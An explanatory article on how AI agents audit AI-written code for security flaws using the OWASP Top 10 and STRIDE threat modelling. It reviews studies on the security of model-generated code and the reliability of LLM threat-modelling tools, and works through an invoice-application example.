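# Security audits of AI-written code by AI agents: OWASP and STRIDE checks and their reliability

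## What an AI security audit checks, and the code it is run on

In an AI security audit, a language model reads a program and reports where an attacker could misuse it. Language models now also write much of the code under review. In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, they write roughly half of the code that developers commit, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode sells software that finds security flaws, which matters for several of its figures below. Developers often start the audit with a ready-made prompt that takes the model through two checklists: the OWASP Top 10, which lists common security risks in web applications, and STRIDE, which lists six kinds of threat to look for in a system's design.

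### The vocabulary of an audit

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never meant to allow. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked seven AI tools for a Python function that takes an image's name from a web address, opens that file in a folder called "images", and sends it to the browser. The version from Google's Gemini used the name without checking it, so a visitor could enter `../../etc/passwd` to reach outside the folder and receive a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. The version from IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access to files outside the folder. Both versions show pictures correctly, so a developer who tries out the page sees no difference between them.

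This weakness is called path traversal and is listed as CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, not a single instance of it in a product. Some entries are much more specific than others. In MITRE's scheme, a "class" is usually not tied to a particular language or technology, while a "variant" is typically tied to just one.

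A static analyser is a conventional program that uses fixed rules to search code for flaws without running it. GitHub's CodeQL, for instance, turns source code into a database that includes the paths along which data flows, then queries it. One of its queries flagged Gemini's function because the name passes unchecked from the web address to the file system. A static analyser finds only what its rules describe. Morkonda and colleagues looked for twelve weakness types. CodeQL found no instances of six of them, including three for which it had no query, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to look for those six instead.

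An audit agent is a language model that uses tools to read a codebase. It opens files, searches for text, runs commands, and chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. On the image server, it might search for every line that opens a file, find Gemini's function, trace the file name back to the visitor's request, and report the problem. Each reported problem is called a finding and includes a location, a severity and an explanation. If another part of the program already rejects names that contain "..", the finding is a false positive, a report of a vulnerability that does not exist.

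An audit can cover a whole codebase (a repository review) or a single code change (a change review). A code change is a set of added and removed lines that a developer proposes to merge into a project, such as the dozen lines that add the image function. On GitHub, developers propose a change by opening a pull request. A change review costs less, but whether the new lines are safe can depend on thousands of existing lines outside the change.

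Precision and recall measure how well an audit does. Suppose a program contains ten real vulnerabilities, and an agent reports eight findings, of which six are real and two are false positives. Its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the real vulnerabilities that it reports, is 6/10, or 60%. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It can reach 100% precision with 10% recall by reporting only the finding it is most sure of, or 100% recall with a precision close to zero by flagging every function in the program. The program's owner can work out precision by checking each finding, but recall is much harder to measure because it requires a full list of the real vulnerabilities, which the owner doesn't have. Some vendors also report precision as the "true positive rate", which in statistics means recall, so a product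 page that uses the term may be giving either number.

### The OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that has published its list of leading web application risks in eight editions. The current one, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), has these categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A01 Broken Access Control | Users can reach data or functions that they have no right to |
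| A02 Security Misconfiguration | Settings are unsafe, such as a debugging page left open to the public |
| A03 Software Supply Chain Failures | Outside packages, build systems or distribution channels bring in outdated or malicious code |
| A04 Cryptographic Failures | Encryption or password protection is missing, weak or misused |
| A05 Injection | The program treats a user's input as a command |
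| A06 Insecure Design | The plan of the system lacks a protection that it needs |
| A07 Authentication Failures | The program can be wrong about who a user is |
| A08 Software or Data Integrity Failures | The program trusts code or data without checking that nobody has altered it |
| A09 Security Logging & Alerting Failures | An attack leaves no record or sets off no alarm |
| A10 Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | An error leaves the system in an unsafe state |

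The last category is new in 2025. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* illustrates it with systems that "fail open". For example, when a login check crashes, the program lets the visitor in instead of turning them away.

Each of the ten OWASP categories groups a set of CWE entries. Broken Access Control (A01) has 40 entries and Software Supply Chain Failures (A03) has only five, so checking A01 involves many more weaknesses than checking A03. Together, the ten categories include 248 of the 968 entries that were in the CWE catalogue when OWASP published the edition. OWASP acknowledges that some overlap between categories is unavoidable.

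To choose the Top 10 categories, OWASP collected test results on more than 2.8 million applications and counted how many had each CWE at least once. Eight categories come from those data. The other two come from a survey of practitioners, because the data include only flaws that testers already know how to look for, mostly by automated means, and developing such a test can take years. Logging and alerting is on the list because practitioners voted for it, and OWASP expects the data always to understate it. The Top 10 is therefore a good guide to flaws found in many other applications, but it is not meant to cover everything that could be wrong with a particular one.

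### STRIDE

STRIDE is older and works differently. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg proposed it inside Microsoft on 1 April 1999, in *The threats to our products*. They wanted every Microsoft product team to use it during the design phase to identify the types of threat its product faced. Security specialists already discussed attackers and categories of threat, but they tended to publish only their conclusions. *20 Years of STRIDE* credits the Microsoft paper with being the first to structure the process of finding threats so that other people could carry it out.

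The name is made of the first letters of six threats. A chart that Microsoft used for teaching pairs each with the security property that it violates. Applied to the database of user profiles behind an online shop, the six lead to questions like these:

- Spoofing (authentication): can someone pass as another customer?
- Tampering (integrity): can someone alter a profile in the database, or on its way there?
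- Repudiation (non-repudiation): can a customer change a delivery address and later deny it, because the shop kept no record?
- Information disclosure (confidentiality): can an outsider read the profiles?
- Denial of service (availability): what happens to the shop if nobody can reach the database?
- Elevation of privilege (authorisation): can an ordinary customer gain an administrator's powers?

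Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* similarly describes the purpose of the six categories as helping people form pointed questions. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the categories overlap a great deal. For example, an attacker who succeeds at elevation of privilege can usually go on to tamper with data. The overlap does little harm when the categories are used to prompt questions, but it does more if someone counts threats per category and treats the totals as a measurement.

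The OWASP Top 10 lists common flaws, while STRIDE gives a reviewer a way to question a design, even before any code exists. A reviewer using the OWASP list will look for database queries that an attacker can hijack, because many applications have had them. With STRIDE, the reviewer thinks about this shop and its records, and asks whether a customer could deny having changed an address. The two overlap in OWASP category A06, Insecure Design, where OWASP recommends threat modelling, which STRIDE provides a structure for.

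### How often models write insecure functions

How much an audit has to find depends on how the code was written. Veracode has run the same test on successive models since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. The flaws are SQL injection, where a visitor's input becomes part of a database command; cross-site scripting, where it becomes a script in someone else's browser; log injection, where it forges entries in the program's log; and the use of weak cryptographic algorithms. In each task, the model has to complete a function described in a comment. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt gives no security guidance. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the result, and the pass rate is the share of tasks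 in which it finds no flaw.

The average pass rate was 55% in the first report and 56% in July 2026. The July edition, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), ranked 11 models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 68% to Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max at 50%. On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. That is one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in November 2025. Veracode described 73% as a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but 68% was the highest score only in the July edition.

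The averages hide a wide split between types of flaw:

| Edition | All tasks | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% |

The October averages in the last row don't match. The developer Jeroen Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that the scores of the 18 models do average 62%, but the four flaw types average only 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%. Unequal numbers of tasks don't seem to explain the gap, because the design in the spring update has exactly 20 tasks for each flaw type and 20 for each language, and the spring figures also show a gap, with flaw types averaging 49% under a headline of 55%. Perhaps the breakdowns pool a different set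 of models, but Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post. Some of the rise may also come from stronger newcomers, since October's test covered 18 models and July's covered 11. The published numbers support a smaller claim than six points of progress, because cross-site scripting improved by three points and the other three flaw types moved by less than one.

Veracode attributes the split to the reasoning needed to avoid each flaw. A safe database query is a familiar pattern on a single line, whereas preventing log injection means following a visitor's input through the program to where it ends up. This is plausible, but the test can do little to confirm it, because each task is a single function, with hardly any program to follow the input through. Java also stands out, at 31% in October against 57% to 64% for the other languages. Veracode hypothesizes that models have learned from large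 amounts of Java code that predates modern security practice.

Several things limit what an auditor can conclude from a pass rate. Veracode chose tasks in which a particular mistake is possible, so a 38% failure rate does not mean that 38% of AI-written code is vulnerable, although the spring update says that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities". The score also weights every flaw equally, while OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent and low in impact, and SQL injection, on which models do well, as rare and high in impact. The analyser's false positives and false negatives affect the score too. Finally, the models worked without the tools or human review that a coding agent has in practice.

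These percentages also don't show whether people would have done better. Morkonda and colleagues summarise earlier research on that question, which has produced conflicting results. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and tended to trust it too much. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, and Asare and colleagues found models largely comparable to human programmers. All of this research is on older models.

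### Proof in place of pattern matching, and the effect of asking for secure code

A static analyser flags code that resembles a known mistake. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) aimed to prove that the mistakes were real. They collected 3,500 pieces of code by sending seven models 500 requests each, with 100 on each of five topics: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. Their tool, COBALT, first picks out suspicious lines by their pattern. Where it can, it then writes the dangerous condition as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make the formula true.

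For example, all seven models produced the C code `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, but 32-bit arithmetic drops multiples of 2³², which leaves 4. The program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and then writes over a billion numbers. Z3 finds such a value of *n* by itself, and Blain and Noiseux count the line as formally proven to be exploitable.

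COBALT found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 pieces of code. The rate was highest for GPT-4o, at 62.4%, and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 48.4%. Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings, equal to about 30% of the pieces. The other findings rely on pattern matching, as an ordinary scanner's would. Blain and Noiseux also picked seven findings and tried to exploit them in running programs. Six attempts succeeded, and Python itself blocked the seventh.

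Z3 proves only that a bad value of *n* exists when *n* may be anything. Whether an attacker can supply that value depends on the surrounding program, which these snippets lack. On a 64-bit system, C would normally do this multiplication in 64 bits, and 2³⁰ + 1 would cause no overflow. The choice of topics also raises the average vulnerability rate. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 67% for memory allocation, both mainly a concern in languages such as C. The three topics closer to a web application had rates of 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography, or about 42% on average. The models were mostly mid-tier, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout, and the study left the larger models of the time for later work. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the firm behind COBALT, and their paper concludes that formal verification of this kind should be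 mandatory for security-critical code.

The same study tested whether asking for secure code helps. On an earlier set of 50 requests given to five models, Blain and Noiseux added an instruction to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. The share of vulnerable pieces fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Mistral Large improved most, from 66% to 54%, and GPT-4o went from 66% to 58%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse by two points, which is one piece of code out of 50. Authentication and cryptography improved modestly, but memory allocation barely changed, even though the instruction mentioned integer overflow.

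Blain and Noiseux call the four points noise and conclude that the insecure patterns come from training data and that a prompt cannot remove them. Missing knowledge is not the whole explanation, since the same models identified most of the proven flaws in their own code when asked to review it. The sample of 250 pieces of code, from models that have since been surpassed, is too limited to show how much instructions help in general, but it is good reason not to rely on an instruction such as "write secure code". The experiment did not test precise requirements, such as that the login page must lock an account after five wrong passwords.

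### Whole applications built by agents

Developers increasingly ask agents to build entire applications, and tests of single functions represent that work poorly. In April 2026, Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati of the research firm Amplifying tested whole applications in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, which compared Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. Each agent received the same six requests in turn: build user accounts, file uploads, search, administrator controls, webhooks (messages that other services send to the application) and a configuration for production. The requests described the features clearly but deliberately left out security. Each agent did this three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript one, for a total of 12 sessions. Ong and Vikati then attacked the running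 applications with 33 tests. In one test, an ordinary user requested the administrator's page, and the application passed if it refused.

On the 25 tests that checked compliance with basic requirements, Claude Code passed 84.7% and Codex 83.3%. The framework mattered far more than the agent. Both agents scored between 92% and 96% on FastAPI and between 73% and 75% on Next.js. FastAPI has built-in tools for checking incoming data and controlling which other websites may call the application, while Next.js leaves both to whoever writes the code. In two of three Next.js sessions, Claude Code built an upload page that accepted Windows programs, and in two of three, Codex wrote incorrect rules for which other websites may call the application. Both agents protected their database queries in every session, which fits Veracode's high scores for SQL injection.

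The agents were more consistent in what they left out. In all 12 sessions, they omitted rate limiting, which slows down or blocks repeated requests, and security headers, which can tell a browser to use only encrypted connections, for example. Twenty rapid failed logins were neither slowed nor blocked. In nine sessions, the application accepted a one-character password, although it hashed the password with a sound algorithm.

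Ong and Vikati also ran four standard scanners over the code, two of them static analysers and two that check outside packages for known vulnerabilities. None of the four reported an issue in any session. A static analyser matches rules against lines of code, so it can't detect a missing login limit, which has no line to match. Veracode's pass rates also come from a static analyser, so they don't measure how often models leave a protection out.

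Twelve sessions is a small sample, and each agent's three FastAPI runs gave identical test results, so those runs are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Amplifying also has a commercial interest, since it offers the same analysis to companies that make developer tools. Ong and Vikati are especially cautious about the rate limiting result, because many companies block repeated logins in a gateway or firewall in front of the application. With that protection, the missing limit may not be a vulnerability, but an auditor who has only the source code cannot tell whether the protection exists.

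## Threat modelling the system with STRIDE

An audit begins with the system around the code, because whether a missing login limit matters depends on what stands in front of the application. A threat model describes the system's parts, the data that moves between them, and what could go wrong at each. Kohnfelder and Garg meant STRIDE for the design phase, but an audit of AI-written code applies it after the code exists. The agent has to reconstruct the design from the files, perhaps because nobody ever drew one.

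### From a diagram to a list of checks

Microsoft's version of the process had four steps: diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and verification. According to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, it was for engineers with only "a modicum of security expertise". For an existing codebase, the work that comes before the code review goes like this:

1. List the components. These are external entities (people and systems that the team doesn't control), processes (running programs) and data stores (databases and files).
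2. Draw the data flows, with an arrow for each connection that carries data.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.
4. Ask the STRIDE questions of every component and every flow.
5. Rank the threats by how much harm they could do and how easily an attacker could carry them out.
6. Turn each threat into a statement about the code that a reviewer can find to be true or false.

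Steps 1 to 3 produce a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* adds a symbol for trust boundaries to the standard symbols for the diagram's four kinds of element. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling* also has the reviewer record the entry points, the assets an attacker would want, and each outside party's access rights.

Not every letter of STRIDE applies to every element. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, reproduce the usual table from a textbook by Shostack:

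| Kind of element | Threats to ask about | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing and repudiation | 2 |
| Process | All six | 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service | 3 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service | 3 |

The last row omits elevation of privilege because a data store holds data and has no privilege level of its own, as Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains. The table is a convention that a reviewer can depart from. For example, if a database holds the audit log, repudiation is also worth considering, since anyone who can edit the log can erase the proof of what they did.

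Microsoft calls this method STRIDE per element. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, each data flow is at risk of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service even if the team doesn't care about all of these threats, so a decision to ignore one is worth recording. There is little evidence that the method works better than others. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) notes that Microsoft has published none, and cites a controlled experiment that found no significant difference in precision, recall or productivity between this method and a variant called STRIDE per interaction. The safest reason to use the table is that reviewers can see which questions were skipped.

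### An invoice-sharing application

Suppose a coding agent has written a small web application for freelancers. A freelancer uploads an invoice as a PDF, and the client views it in a browser. The client pays through an outside payment provider, which then reports the payment in a message to the application. One program, the API, handles all requests. It stores accounts and invoice records in a database and the PDFs in a file store.

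| Element | Kind | Letters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | External entity | S, R | 2 |
| Payment provider | External entity | S, R | 2 |
| API | Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 6 |
| Database | Data store | T, I, D | 3 |
| File store | Data store | T, I, D | 3 |
| Browser to API and back | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
| Payment provider to API | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
| API to database and back | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
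| API to file store and back | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
| Total | | | 28 |

The number of questions depends on how the reviewer draws the diagram. Drawing each of the three two-way connections as two arrows would give seven flows and 37 questions for the same program. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how risky a system is.

The main trust boundary lies between the internet and the API, and two of the flows cross it. Here are answers to nine of the 28 questions:

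| Element and letter | Question | Answer | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment provider, S | Can someone else report a payment? | Yes. The API never verifies who sent the message | The route verifies the provider's signature before it changes an invoice |
| API, I | Can one customer read another's invoice? | Yes. The API checks that the user has logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs | Every query for an invoice also tests who may see it |
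| Browser, R | Can a freelancer change the payout account and later deny it? | Yes. The database keeps only the current account | Each change leaves a record of the user and the time |
| API, E | Can an ordinary user act as an administrator? | No. Every administrator route calls the same role check | No route avoids that check |
| Database, T | Can a visitor alter records by SQL injection? | No. The code keeps input separate from commands | No query is built by joining text and input |
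| API, D | Can one user exhaust the server? | Unknown. The code has no upload limit, but a gateway might | The owner confirms a limit, or the code sets one |
| File store, I | Can an outsider open the PDFs? | Unknown. The storage settings are not in the repository | The settings in the cloud account forbid public access |
| Browser to API, I | Can someone on the network read the traffic? | Unknown. The API accepts unencrypted requests, but a proxy might add encryption | The public address accepts only encrypted connections |
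| API to database, T | Can someone alter a query on its way? | Accepted risk. Both programs run on one machine | The answer changes if the database moves |

The payment message shows how STRIDE can reveal missing code. When a client pays, the provider sends a request to `/webhooks/payment` that contains the invoice number and the word "paid". The API looks up the invoice and marks it as paid. The feature works when a developer tests it with a real payment, but anyone who knows the address can send the same request without an account or a payment. Payment providers commonly sign their messages with a secret they share with the application, but this route doesn't check the signature. A reviewer who reads the route line by line may find nothing wrong, but would notice the missing check by asking whether someone can pose as the payment provider.

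The second row involves a boundary that the diagram doesn't show. All customers reach the API through the same element, the browser, but they must not see each other's records. A customer viewing `/invoices/1041` can change the number to 1042 and read another customer's invoice. Asking whether "an outsider" can read invoices would miss this threat, because the attacker has a valid login. A good threat model for an application with many customers includes other customers as possible attackers.

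The forged payment ranks first because an attacker needs only one request and no account. Reading other customers' invoices is a close second, and would rank first if the invoices contained medical details. The check in the last column then becomes a specific task for the code review, such as "Verify that the payment route checks the signature before its first write to the database." A second person can confirm the result of that task, which they couldn't do for one as vague as "review webhook security."

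### How agents carry it out

*STRIDE GPT*, an open-source tool, originally generated threats from a written description of an application. Version 0.10 added an analysis of a GitHub repository's README and key files, and version 0.16 introduced agents that explore a whole codebase. A planning model divides the code into subsystems based on a sample of the project's key files. For each subsystem, an agent lists, searches and reads files, then reports threats. A final pass looks for threats that span several subsystems, and the tool then draws a data flow diagram. The user can have a stronger model do the planning and final pass while a cheaper one explores the code.

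This order differs from the manual procedure, in which the analyst draws the diagram first and derives the questions from it. In STRIDE GPT's codebase mode, an element's presence in the diagram doesn't prove that an agent asked the six questions about it. The tool's documentation includes a sample report on a fictional payments service. Its diagram would yield 31 questions if counted like the invoice application's, and its two subsystem tables list four threats. The sample only illustrates the layout, so it doesn't show how thorough the tool is. But a reader of such a report can't tell which of the other questions the agent answered with "no" and which it never asked. To find out, the reader would have to request a row for every question, including those that found no threat.

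From version 0.20, the agent must quote the code behind each threat, and the tool compares the quotation with the file on disk. In the sample report, one threat is that an ordinary user can issue refunds because the code checks for a login but not for a role. The report gives the file and lines 31 to 38. If the tool can't find a quotation in the file, it keeps the threat and marks it as unverified. This check exposes invented code, but it can't establish that real code is vulnerable. A missing protection is also hard to quote. For the forged payment, the agent could only cite the route where the signature check should be.

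Garry Tan's /cso prompt, part of a collection called gstack, leaves more of the method to the agent. It gives the agent the role of chief security officer and leads it through phases numbered 0 to 14. In phase 0, the agent identifies the languages and frameworks from files such as `package.json`, then reads the project's instructions, README and main configuration files. It writes a short summary of the components, their connections, the trust boundaries, the path of user input and the assumptions the code relies on. In phase 1, the agent counts what an attacker can reach, including public routes, administrator routes, upload points, outside integrations and background jobs. The two phases can be used to check each other. If the agent counts a webhook receiver in the invoice application in phase 1 but the phase 0 summary has no payment provider, the summary is incomplete.

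STRIDE comes in phase 10. In a copy of *cso* adapted for a tool called BitFun, the agent considers six short questions for each major component, such as whether users can deny their actions and whether there is an audit trail. The six questions are the same for every kind of component. Data flows get no questions of their own, although the tampering question mentions data in transit. If the agent counts the API, the database and the file store as the invoice application's major components, it considers 18 questions. These cover elevation of privilege for the database, which the usual table omits, but not impersonation of the payment provider. In a separate phase, the agent searches for webhooks without signature checks, so the audit could still find the forged payment.

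The agent models threats in phase 10, after it has searched the code for the OWASP categories, so the threats cannot guide that search. Runs limited to infrastructure or to the OWASP list skip STRIDE, and a later filter discards most findings about denial of service. A user who wants the threat model to guide the review can run it separately beforehand and give the agent the resulting table.

### What the repository leaves out

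Three answers in the invoice table are "unknown" because they depend on the gateway, proxy or storage settings around the running program, which reading more code would not reveal. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example from AP2, Google's protocol for letting AI agents make payments, which leaves many deployment choices to whoever implements it. The paper compares five ways of deploying AP2 and finds that a threat could be absent in one, present in another and worse in a third.

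Business rules are just as hard to infer from code. If the invoice application lets anyone with a certain link open an invoice without logging in, that could be an information leak or a feature that lets clients forward invoices to their accountants, and the code would be identical. The code also doesn't show whom the owner trusts. A route that lets support staff open every invoice is proper in one company and a serious breach of policy in another. Sensitivity depends on the users, too. A therapist's invoices reveal who is in therapy, while a window cleaner's reveal very little, even though the database column has the same name in both cases.

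An agent that lacks these facts can assume the usual ones and still write a confident threat model. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from Amazon Web Services that asks the user instead. One agent reads the repository and infers the technology, services, authentication, data flows and deployment. The system can then pause at three points. First, the user confirms or corrects the inferred description, including the sensitivity of the data. Next, an interviewing agent asks what stage of deployment the application has reached and follows up on the answer. After the system lists the threats, the user checks whether they make sense and are prioritised correctly, and identifies false positives and missing threats. Leo and colleagues say that the output needs expert review before production use.

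Someone using a plain prompt can get part of the same benefit by writing half a page of facts before the run: where the application runs, what stands in front of it, who its users are, what each user may see, and which data would do the most damage if it leaked. The agent should list any other assumptions it made. In the invoice example, "assumes that the PDF store is private" is more useful than a table that leaves the threat out.

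### How many threats the models find

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, measured the effect of such information using two deliberately vulnerable applications: AzureGoat, with seven known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an online bank with 63. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, running GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed STRIDE-based rules. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but no list of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one generated threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

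On AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA covered all seven vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered four. On VulnBank, Microsoft's tool covered 35 of 63 (56%). ThreMoLIA covered 46 (73%) with only the data flow diagram and 54 (86%) with some project documentation. With more documentation, it covered 52, but the two documented versions combined covered 58 (92%). Ten of VulnBank's vulnerabilities involve an AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool missed all of them. These ten explain only part of the gap, because on the other 53 Microsoft's tool covered 66% and ThreMoLIA's combined result covered 91%.

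These figures are high, but the task was easier than an audit. Adamov and colleagues supplied the diagrams, so GPT-5 did not have to reconstruct the system from code. Their score is a form of recall, so it does not penalise irrelevant threats, and a single broad threat may cover several vulnerabilities. They renamed both applications in case GPT-5's training data included them, which reduces that risk but does not remove it.

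Aviv and colleagues found lower coverage on an unfamiliar system. They had built a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2 with another method, MAESTRO, which focuses on AI agents and their interactions. To test whether STRIDE would find the same threats, they ran STRIDE GPT with GPT-5.3 once for each of the five deployment types, changing only the deployment in the protocol's description. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios, and GPT-5.5 compared every catalogue threat with all of them. Coverage was "full" if the scenarios included the affected part, the failure, its effect and the relevant deployment conditions. It was "partial" if they included the core of the threat but missed or generalised a detail specific to AP2.

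| Family of threats | Full | Partial | Not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent understands | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Impersonating an authorised party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Subverting suppliers and sources of trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Mixing up or reusing transaction state | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Leaving actions unaccountable | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE GPT found two thirds of the threats in the catalogue at least in part, and 40% in full. It did best on impersonation, with eight of nine, and worst on accountability, with three of seven. STRIDE has a category for repudiation, which corresponds closely to accountability, but the tool still missed most of those threats. Every threat in the tool's 124 rows was already in the catalogue. The rows overlapped heavily and together supported only 32 catalogue entries, so counting them would greatly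 overestimate what the tool found.

The researchers compiled the catalogue themselves, and it does not cover everything that can go wrong with AP2. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 threats that STRIDE GPT had missed and ultimately concluded that all were valid and distinct from those it had found. But neither they nor the researchers rechecked whether any row matched one of the 16. GPT-5.5 could therefore have overlooked a match, which would understate agreement, while the shared descriptions of the protocol may have raised it. The researchers also ran STRIDE GPT only once per deployment type, so it is unclear how much its list would change on a second run. On VulnBank, combining two ThreMoLIA outputs gave four more vulnerabilities than the better output alone, which is a reason to run a threat model more than once.

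*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two applications with biometric login against four baselines representing novice and expert threat modellers. The tools' threats resembled the human ones to some extent, but their relative performance was low, and they did worst on the threats that experts identify. How the models were prompted mattered about as much as their reasoning ability. Software matched the threats by similarity of wording and meaning, so it may have missed some that were the same in substance. Models have improved since, but the other experiments here didn't include human threat modellers, so they can't show whether the gap to experts has closed.

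Finding a threat is also different from describing it well. Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest, a system of several agents, on seven sample applications. A panel of language models scored the output, another model tried to refute the scores, and human experts could review them. On a scale from 0 to 1, threats, attack trees (diagrams of the steps towards an attacker's goal) and mitigations scored between 0.63 and 0.68 for quality. These scores don't measure how many threats the system missed. Giving the whole task to the same model in a single call produced items of equal or better quality, but ThreatForest covered more.

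### How well they choose the letters

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* tested a narrower skill, assigning STRIDE categories to threats already described (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026). The researchers, at Carleton University in Canada, gave eight models six threats to 5G mobile networks. Four of the models had extra training on telecommunications or security texts. The researchers varied the prompt, the format and the way the model picks its words, which made 52 configurations. Each threat could belong to several of the six STRIDE categories, so there were 36 yes-or-no decisions, of which 14 should have been "yes".

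The main measure was the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Pourhanifeh and colleagues multiplied it by the share of valid outputs. The best configuration, Llama 3.1 8B with worked examples in the prompt, found 11 of the 14 correct letters and added seven wrong ones, for a precision of 61%, a recall of 79% and an F1 score of 69%. A rule that assigned all six letters to every threat would find all 14, add 22 wrong ones and score 56%. Only eight of the 52 configurations scored higher than this rule.

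Larger models usually did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient" for reliable threat modelling. With the most predictable way of picking words, one-billion-parameter models averaged 39% and three-billion-parameter models 36%, while the two groups of eight-billion-parameter models averaged 50% and 55%. Specialist training didn't reliably help. Some outputs contained labels outside STRIDE or an explanation that contradicted the chosen letter, and none expressed uncertainty.

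All eight models are much smaller than those that power coding agents in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current audit agent would do. The test also covered only six threats, and some descriptions made it easier by giving away the answer. For example, the description of eavesdropping mentioned information disclosure, spoofing and tampering by name.

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar et al., 2025), an earlier Carleton study, used larger commercial models. According to Carleton University, it tested five models on six 5G threats with four prompting techniques. In one threat, an attacker runs a fake version of the network component that manages phones' access and collects users' data. The models labelled this threat from the component's point of view, while the reference answer took the user's and listed only information disclosure. Spoofing would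 also be a defensible label, since the attack is an impersonation. The right STRIDE categories depend on the point of view taken, so the prompt should specify it. The models also tended to miss what an attack leads to. For eavesdropping, nearly all of them chose information disclosure and left out the spoofing and tampering that follow if the attacker replays the captured traffic.

### Recognising a poor threat model

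Generic threats are the easiest failure to spot, because the sentence still holds when a reader replaces the application's name with that of a different product. "An attacker could intercept data in transit" fits any web application. A threat specific to this one is "anyone who knows the address of the payment route can mark an invoice as paid". For a system with facial recognition, Verreydt and colleagues report that ChatGPT warned of brute-force attacks and recommended rate limiting, which they describe as mindlessly repeating common security knowledge. STRIDE GPT listed the advice to log all login attempts as a threat, although logging is a protection. They propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, give reasons why the threat matters, and fit the system. Language models can meet that standard. Where a traditional tool produces "User can be spoofed",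 one model described an attacker holding up a good photograph of the user to the camera.

A wrong STRIDE letter does little harm if the threat is clear and someone reads it, but it matters when the letter determines what happens next. Suppose the agent notices that the invoice application allows unlimited login attempts. It could file this under spoofing, as a way to guess passwords and take over accounts, or under denial of service, as a way to overload the server. In the second case, a filter that discards denial of service threats will remove it. Users should therefore judge a threat by the attack it describes and be careful about sorting or deleting by letter.

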